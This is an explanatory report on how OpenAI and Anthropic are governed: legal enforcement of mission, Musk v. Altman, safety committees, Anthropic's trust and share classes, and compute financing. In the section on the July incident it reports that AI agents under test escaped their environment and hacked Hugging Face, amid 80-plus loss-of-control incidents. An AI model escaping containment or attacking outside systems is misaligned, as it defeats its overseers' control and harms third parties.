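The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, but most of them also sit on the board of the company they oversee. If they neglected that duty, someone with the right to sue would have to take them to court. For a charity, that is usually a state attorney general. For a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), it is a shareholder with a large enough stake. The people the mission is meant to benefit usually can't sue in either case.

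### Charitable trusts and restricted gifts

In a charitable trust, someone holds money or property and has to use it for a charitable purpose. The law holds the directors of a nonprofit corporation to a similar duty, although the corporation isn't exactly a trust. The directors of a food bank can buy new trucks or move to a bigger warehouse, but they can't turn the food bank into a golf club or divide its savings among themselves.

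A donor can restrict a gift to a narrower purpose than the charity's own. If a donor gives a university $1 million and specifies in writing that it is for malaria research, the university can't spend the money on cancer research. If the donor gives the same amount without conditions, the university may use it for anything within its charitable purpose, even if the donor privately hoped it would fund malaria research.

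Donors often can't sue to enforce a restriction on their gift, even if they put it in writing. American courts have traditionally held that donors give up their legal interest in money when they donate it, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The exceptions vary by state. A donor may be able to sue if the gift agreement reserved that right or required the charity to return the money if it broke the terms. The charity's directors can generally sue too, though this means suing their colleagues.

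Members of the public have less power than donors to enforce a nonprofit's mission. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If every beneficiary could sue, OpenAI would have about eight billion potential plaintiffs, and an ordinary charity might spend much of its budget on lawsuits from beneficiaries who disliked its choices. Giving the right to sue to one official avoids this problem, but enforcement then depends on whether that official wants to act and has the staff to do it.

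Outsiders can still ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025, about 60 nonprofits and labor groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to go to court over OpenAI's planned conversion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Bonta had to respond to the petition but did not have to sue. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control a month later. Bonta was already investigating, so it is hard to tell how much the petition contributed.

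### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024 Elon Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, sued it, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, paid to a charitable trust rather than to him. He also wanted Altman off the board.

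Accounts differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. Coverage of the trial, including the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), put the figure at $38 million, while Musk said in his first complaint against OpenAI, in early 2024, that he had given more than $44 million. OpenAI's statement that he gave less than a third of $137 million is consistent with either figure.

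OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control of it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos.

After a three-week trial in May 2026, jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so its timing depended on when the alleged breach happened and when he should have known about it. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that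 it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive." It did address the substance of Musk's timeline, which the jurors evidently did not believe, but **the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission** or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Molo said Musk planned to appeal. Musk would have to overcome a finding of fact, which appeals courts rarely overturn, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one.

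The time limit makes it difficult for donors to sue when a charity changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024, it could reply that he had waited too long. California gives its attorney general longer, generally ten years, to bring such claims.

Musk had also named Bonta in the lawsuit. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Bonta asked the judge in early 2025 to dismiss him from it, partly under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally stops private parties from suing a state in federal court. Bonta continued his own investigation instead. He also didn't have the conflict of interest that OpenAI's lawyers used against Musk, who had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. Few donors can afford a case of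 this size, and those who can may have reasons for suing other than protecting the mission.

### What a shareholder needs

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the company's other duties only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of its outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

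The difference is very large for a big company. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict, so a 2% stake would have cost about $17 billion. The Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank each own more than 2%, but an employee with a few million dollars in stock would need many other shareholders to join them. If OpenAI goes public at a similar value, that employee could qualify alone. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, an advocacy group could qualify by buying $2 million of stock.

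Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue, because the law accepts almost any informed and disinterested decision by a PBC's directors. The same threshold applies to shareholders who think the board cares too much about safety and too little about profit, and they are probably the more likely plaintiffs because they stand to make money by winning. A stock market listing therefore makes it easier to sue a PBC's directors for neglecting profit as well as for neglecting the mission.

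The public still has no claim against the directors, although someone harmed by a PBC's product may be able to sue the company under other laws.

### What California and Delaware obtained

The attorneys general had much more leverage than Musk or a small shareholder, because OpenAI needed assurance that they would not sue to block its recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser. California's investigation took a year and a half and included "extensive negotiations", according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

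The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the company's restructuring. OpenAI made largely the same main commitments to both states. The California memorandum is a contract that neither side can end alone, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

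| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the company | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | The Foundation's board can choose to give up the special stock that carries these powers |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The memorandum does not define "safety and security" |
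| Model releases | A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release | OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker rights for its special stock, or a move out of the state | The attorney general gets time to prepare a lawsuit, but no veto |
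| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two directors sit only on the Foundation's board | All the others can sit on both boards |
| Public reporting | The company reports on its progress toward the mission at least annually | There is no calendar date and no list of required contents |

The rule on safety decisions is the largest departure from ordinary PBC law. Suppose testers want two more weeks with a model, and the delay would cost the company $200 million. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the risk. OpenAI's directors must ignore the cost to shareholders and consider only which choice better serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The rule also gives them a good defense if investors sue over the lost revenue.

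But the mission is broad enough that a director who wanted to release the model could still argue that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, or that the mission depends on revenue. The rule clearly covers releasing a dangerous model, since that is a safety decision, but it is less clear whether it also covers a military contract or the budget for monitoring.

The mission's wording adds to the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings over the years and found that the current mission no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, told the magazine that this would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The memorandum partly addresses his concern by giving safety decisions special treatment. But under the memorandum, directors must still judge those decisions by the mission,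 so a court has less text to rely on when reviewing them if the mission doesn't mention safety.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand safeguards or stop a release even when a model falls within the company's own risk limits. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, with Altman as one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board and can attend all of the company's board meetings, but only as an observer.

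An attorney general also has their own priorities. The memorandum opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and its first numbered commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state. A state that benefits so much from a company may be reluctant to punish it, although Bonta did sue OpenAI about a year later.

### The committee's record

The best public evidence of how the SSC has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him describing "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had also delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

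The committee has therefore used its power, and critics could not say the same of the nonprofit's control before the recapitalization. But nobody has disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. It is hard to tell why the company has not resisted. It may respect the committee, or the delays may have done it little harm. There could also be few formal requests because staff hold back models they expect the committee to question.

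Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money, whatever their legal form (Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Two delays that OpenAI accepted without argument are weak evidence against her conclusion. A halt that made OpenAI give up a major launch would be much stronger evidence.

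### A year of compliance

The same Not For Private Gain review, from September 2026, assesses 20 of OpenAI's commitments. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, and consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They still rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach. They called three "potentially noncompliant" and rated the other four partly met, uncertain or too early to judge. The lawyers could confirm compliance on only five because OpenAI publishes so little about these arrangements.

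Their most practical complaint is about staff. The SSC's directors are part-time, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the directors supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, saw the nonprofit's role differently. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said research and safety were the company's job and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A supervisory board can reasonably leave research to the company, but the SSC has no publicly known equivalent of the outside auditors who usually report to a company's audit committee.

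The Foundation could fix this itself, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC lacks help, it is most likely because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on it.

Most of those directors have divided responsibilities. The two who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, also reports that Altman, Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI has a $20 billion contract.

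**OpenAI appointed the second nonprofit-only director before the deadline.** On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced AI for the U.S. government. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum" because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

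The choice of Christiano went beyond the minimum. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he estimated the risk at 15% over the next three years. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that people should judge AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the SSC is hard to judge, because almost everything known about its decisions comes from testimony in a lawsuit that its members did not start.

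**It is unclear whether OpenAI has published its first annual report on the mission.** It had not done so by the September review, but the reviewers expected the report soon because the recapitalization closed in late October 2025. They asked OpenAI to explain in it what counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has intervened, and whether the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing. The memorandum requires none of that detail, so a short report about the company's achievements might well satisfy it.

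### The July incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI had not released some of the models involved, which made the incident a difficult test for the committee. The SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded safer testing if it knew of earlier warning signs, but whether it knew is not public. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

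Attorneys general from fifteen states quickly joined in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On November 16, Bonta sued both the company and the Foundation, accusing them of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

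He sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. This probably makes his case easier to prove, because a judge can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what it did, without deciding whether its directors served all of humanity.

Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

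The lawsuit also suggests that the 2025 memorandum did not give the state all the information it wanted. OpenAI had agreed to have senior staff meet Bonta's office every quarter and to give the office timely information about the company's operations. Yet in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with material already public.

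OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the incident, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If California wins penalties against both the company and the Foundation, the Foundation will presumably pay its share from money it holds for charity.

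## Voting control at Anthropic: the trust, the founders and the investors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power to choose OpenAI's directors, but it also owns about a quarter of OpenAI's stock, so it gains when the company does. Since Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, seven co-founders have controlled most of the votes on matters the trust doesn't decide. Investors can't outvote the trust or the founders. These rules protect Anthropic's safety commitments quite well from investors but less well from the founders, who can overrule the trust if the employees agree.

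### The trust before the public offering

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to make most of its board less dependent on shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that companies often pay directors in stock, which gives them a financial reason to side with the shareholders who elect them.

The trustees hold their power through a special stock, Class T, which at first let them elect one of five directors. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Investing more money could therefore let the trust choose most of the board sooner. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust's share grew to four.

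Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Like the self-selecting directors at Ben & Jerry's, they are well protected from the owners and accountable to few other people. Because the terms are short, a majority of trustees can also wait a few months and then decline to re-elect a colleague who disagrees with them.

The trustees had a right to advance notice of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The right to notice does not let the trustees block a decision, but it gives them time to act through the directors they elected.

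Before the offering, investors had one board seat of their own. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi to it. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president.

The investors' director once had more power than a single vote. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so even if the trust's four had voted together on one of those matters, they would still have needed the investors' director or another director to join them. loops found that the September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, though an unpublished agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

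Investors might also have been able to remove the trust. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the threshold. loops found no such override in the September charter, which allowed Class T stock to convert into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to remove the trust without its consent therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. Anthropic also had not published a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed and that might have limited which directors it could choose.

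The trust agreement reportedly lets Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust in court. This is probably a safeguard against trustees who break their own rules, not a way for investors to reverse decisions they dislike. Still, it lets the company and its investors police trustees who are supposed to be independent of both.

### Five classes of stock

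Anthropic replaced this arrangement when it went public. Its registration statement describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | Yes | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
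| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' share of this vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each would carry half as much voting power, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

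The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their share of the vote. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. If those shares are about 5%, the company has roughly 17 billion shares, and the seven founders own about 10% of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that one vote per share would have given them a limited voice.

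A founder can give away 98% of that stock and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control the general vote. Each would have about 4.8 million shares left, worth roughly $400 million at the $83 offer price given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so they can fulfill it without giving up control.

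The seven are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

Amazon's stake is held in Class N stock and capped at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Class N stock is non-voting, though Delaware law can give its holders a vote in unusual cases, such as a charter change that would specifically harm their class. When a partner such as Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to Class A stock, which the buyer can vote.

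Before the offering, investors could elect one director. The trust and the founders' company can now elect every director between them, so investors have less formal power over the board. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

### Three votes under the new rules

Suppose Anthropic delays a model for six months on safety grounds, its share price halves, and investors want to replace the management. The board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, but investors could propose a resolution calling for a change or run candidates for the three board seats the trust doesn't control. Even if every Class A share were voted their way, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. In practice they would do worse, because the founders vote Class A shares too.

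The investors' best chance of electing their candidates would be a split among the founders. A majority of the founders in the group decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four of the seven can direct all of it. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote divides in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, three founders might support the investors' candidates, three oppose them and one abstain. If Class A holders favored the candidates by 60% to 40%, the Class F vote would also divide 60 to 40, and the candidates would win.

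In such a split, small holdings of Class A stock could matter. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities as well as his own, according to Rijo. But even if the investors won all three seats, the four directors chosen by the trust would outnumber theirs.

The trustees can generally remove a director they elected by voting their single share. The founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to these seats, and public shareholders have no vote on them.

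The trustees could also force a change of management this way. They have no authority over daily operations or strategy, so they can't fire the chief executive or halt a release themselves. But they could replace their four directors with people who would, and four votes out of seven are enough. They would have to choose those people carefully, since a director owes her duties to the company and can't just take instructions from whoever elected her. The process could also take months, so it is a poor way to stop an imminent launch.

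Finally, suppose the trustees replace all four directors, and the founders and employees want to overrule them. The founders can't do it with the general vote alone. An ordinary charter amendment wouldn't work either, because Delaware law normally requires the board to approve an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's directors hold a majority of its seats.

The employees' stock gives the founders another way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. Popular AI describes Class E stock as carrying a vote on specified protections. An earlier report by The Information, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) summarizes, described employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

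The strength of this check depends on how many employees must agree. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff eventually signed the petition against their board in 2023, so they would have met even a 90% threshold. Many employees also own ordinary shares, which would fall in value if the trust halted a profitable product.

The change still makes it harder for later funders to weaken an early commitment. In 2023, a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders had the final say, and new investors could have joined that group by buying shares. New investors can't buy Class E or Class F stock, so an investor who wants to weaken the trust now has to persuade the founders and staff.

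### If the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to Business Standard, a founder must also keep a minimum number of shares to count. Before the share disappears, as few as two founders could direct 50.1% of the general vote, since two would be a majority if only three were left. Those two could be the Amodeis, who are brother and sister.

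Once the share is gone, Class A holders will decide the general vote. The board will also split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies have long used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting. In a typical year, only two or three of Anthropic's seven seats would come up for election, and some of those would belong to the trust.

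Investors could eventually win the three other seats but not a majority. The trust's Class T share doesn't expire, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees' position would then be closer to the OpenAI Foundation's, with no founders above them holding most of the general vote.

Anthropic also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who isn't bound by the mission. Its directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is weak because a public benefit corporation's directors have wide discretion to favor profit, and the new holder would choose most of them.

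### What the trustees have done

The trustees have acted publicly mainly by appointing directors, and they have been slow to do so. Jay Kreps, the first director they elected, joined in May 2024, about a year after Anthropic set up the trust. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. In 2026 the trustees added Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and then Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

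Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave directors elected by the trust a four-to-three majority on the board, nearly three years after the trust began. The majority lasted only a few weeks, until Kreps resigned in May and left the board split three to three. His seat was still empty in early October, according to loops. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

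For more than four months, the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one, and Dario Amodei held the deciding vote on most questions. The trustees still had the right to fill the empty seat and could have done so as soon as they agreed on a candidate.

They may have had good reasons for the delay. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and it must be hard to find experienced executives whose companies neither compete with Anthropic nor sell to it. A bad appointment could also do more damage than a vacancy. But if a dispute had arisen during those months, the trust would have entered it without a majority.

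The trust has also had vacancies. Lichtenberg reported in late October that four of its five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and government adviser on national security, who joined in October.

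Apart from electing directors, the trustees influence the company mostly through advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the registration statement, in which Anthropic said the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, unless the article means that the trust can stop decisions through the directors. If the trustees advised against releasing a model, executives could release it anyway, and the trustees' remedy would be to replace directors. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has more power here because it can halt a release itself.

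### The argument over the trust's strength

The case for Anthropic's structure is that investors can't use their votes to override the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the problem. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk as an owner, refusing him would have breached their duties to shareholders because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth, Gadinis told Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

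Even if a buyer offered twice Anthropic's market price, either the trust's four directors or the founders could block the sale. A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, and the directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the mission against the money. DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's relied instead on their buyers' promises after they were sold.

This is a strong defense against investors, but it leaves the founders with a lot of power. They run the company, hold most of the general vote and need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on that committee, KSL reported.

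The founders' defenders can point out that they started Anthropic out of concern about safety. At the opening bell on Nasdaq, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth also weakens their financial motive, though the remaining fifth of each founder's stock was worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

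The founders could change their minds about safety, however, perhaps because of the company's needs. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If the founders' priorities changed, their control would protect the new ones as firmly as it protects the current ones. A better reply to concerns about their control is that they can't override the trust quietly or alone. They would have to win over the staff, and a listed company would have trouble keeping such a fight secret.

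Another objection is that none of the current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic's registration statement describes them as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", and their backgrounds easily match the last three fields. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees, but he left the trust in 2024. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The same could apply to the board's committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

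Trustees who depend on Anthropic's executives to explain the evidence will find it hard to overrule them, which seems a fairly serious problem. If the executives called a model safe and some of the company's researchers disagreed, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe. Anthropic could reasonably answer that trustees mainly need independence and good judgment about people, and Bernanke has made decisions in a financial crisis. Trustees can also ask specialists for advice, but they still have to know when to act.

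Critics also complain that Anthropic disclosed the rules late. loops argued in October 2026 that it should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement because the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI. A private company has no general duty to publish such documents, and Anthropic disclosed much of the structure in the registration statement later that month. By then the trust was more than three years old, and employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic partly because of the trust had been unable to check how easily someone could remove it.

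No public conflict has tested the trust, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trustees may agree with the founders and so have had no reason to confront them, or they may have avoided a confrontation they expected to lose. Their appointments are consistent with both explanations. If the trust's directors blocked a profitable release that the founders wanted, and the decision held, that would be much better evidence that the trust can constrain the founders.

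Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Anthropic's trustees would have some advantages over that board. They don't run the company, so they could keep their positions while new directors faced the pressure, and they could explain a decision in public. But they have no more power than OpenAI's directors had to stop researchers from resigning, and they can't make a supplier keep providing computers on terms the company can afford. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, but Anthropic depends on both for the computing its models need.

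## Financing and computing contracts as a source of pressure

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but both have promised it more money if certain conditions are met. Anthropic has also agreed to buy so much computing power that it will have to keep growing for years to pay the bill. These funders may never need to ask for anything, because Anthropic's managers already know how much a delayed model could cost the company. OpenAI has had a similar relationship with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

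### Money that depends on growth

In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request through 2030, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Access to the additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in some of its computing contracts. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the money tied to it. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but Rijo noted that the company blacked them out in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

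Anthropic can still delay a model for safety reasons if it has a revenue target, but the target makes the delay more expensive. A fall in revenue could also hold up Google's money when Anthropic needs it more.

Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, released in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Rijo describes the suppliers' terms as partly tied to how many chips arrive, so Amazon's own deliveries may matter as much as anything Anthropic does. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. These conditions reward expansion and don't depend directly on the release of a particular model, but Anthropic could lose access to the money if it paused its expansion.

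Google and AMD have already paid part of the conditional money they promised, by buying stock when Anthropic went public in November. Google bought another $10 billion and AMD bought $2.5 billion. The main terms are now as follows.

| Company | Stake after the offering | Further money, and what it depends on | What Anthropic has agreed to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4% | Up to $10 billion; revenue targets and computing contracts | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 |
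| Amazon | 14.6% | Up to $15 billion; computing capacity milestones | At least $110 billion through April 2036 |
| AMD | 0.2% | Up to $2.5 billion; delivery and installation of its chips | Payments under a July 2026 hardware agreement |
| Broadcom | 0.1% | Up to $42 billion in credit, for chip rent only | About $125.2 billion over five years |

The Amazon and Google stakes come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as cited by Zinner. Amazon's stake appears to exceed its 12% limit, which Amazon has chosen not to waive, but the limit is probably calculated from a larger share count. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the shares now outstanding, but about 10.7% of the 18.1 billion that would exist if Anthropic issued all the shares it has promised to employees, Amazon and others. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), Amazon would own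 23.6% without the limit.

Google's limit is 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, so neither gives Anthropic much protection.

### Bills that don't shrink with demand

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum amount even if it doesn't use their computers. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft deal. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time.

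By November 10, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

The total overstates what Anthropic is certain to owe. About $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). The remainder is still about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

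Broadcom's financing adds debt to these purchase commitments. Anthropic is leasing TPUs, AI chips that Google and Broadcom developed together. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, a form of debt that can convert into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $10 billion of notes at 9% would grow to about $15.6 billion over five years.

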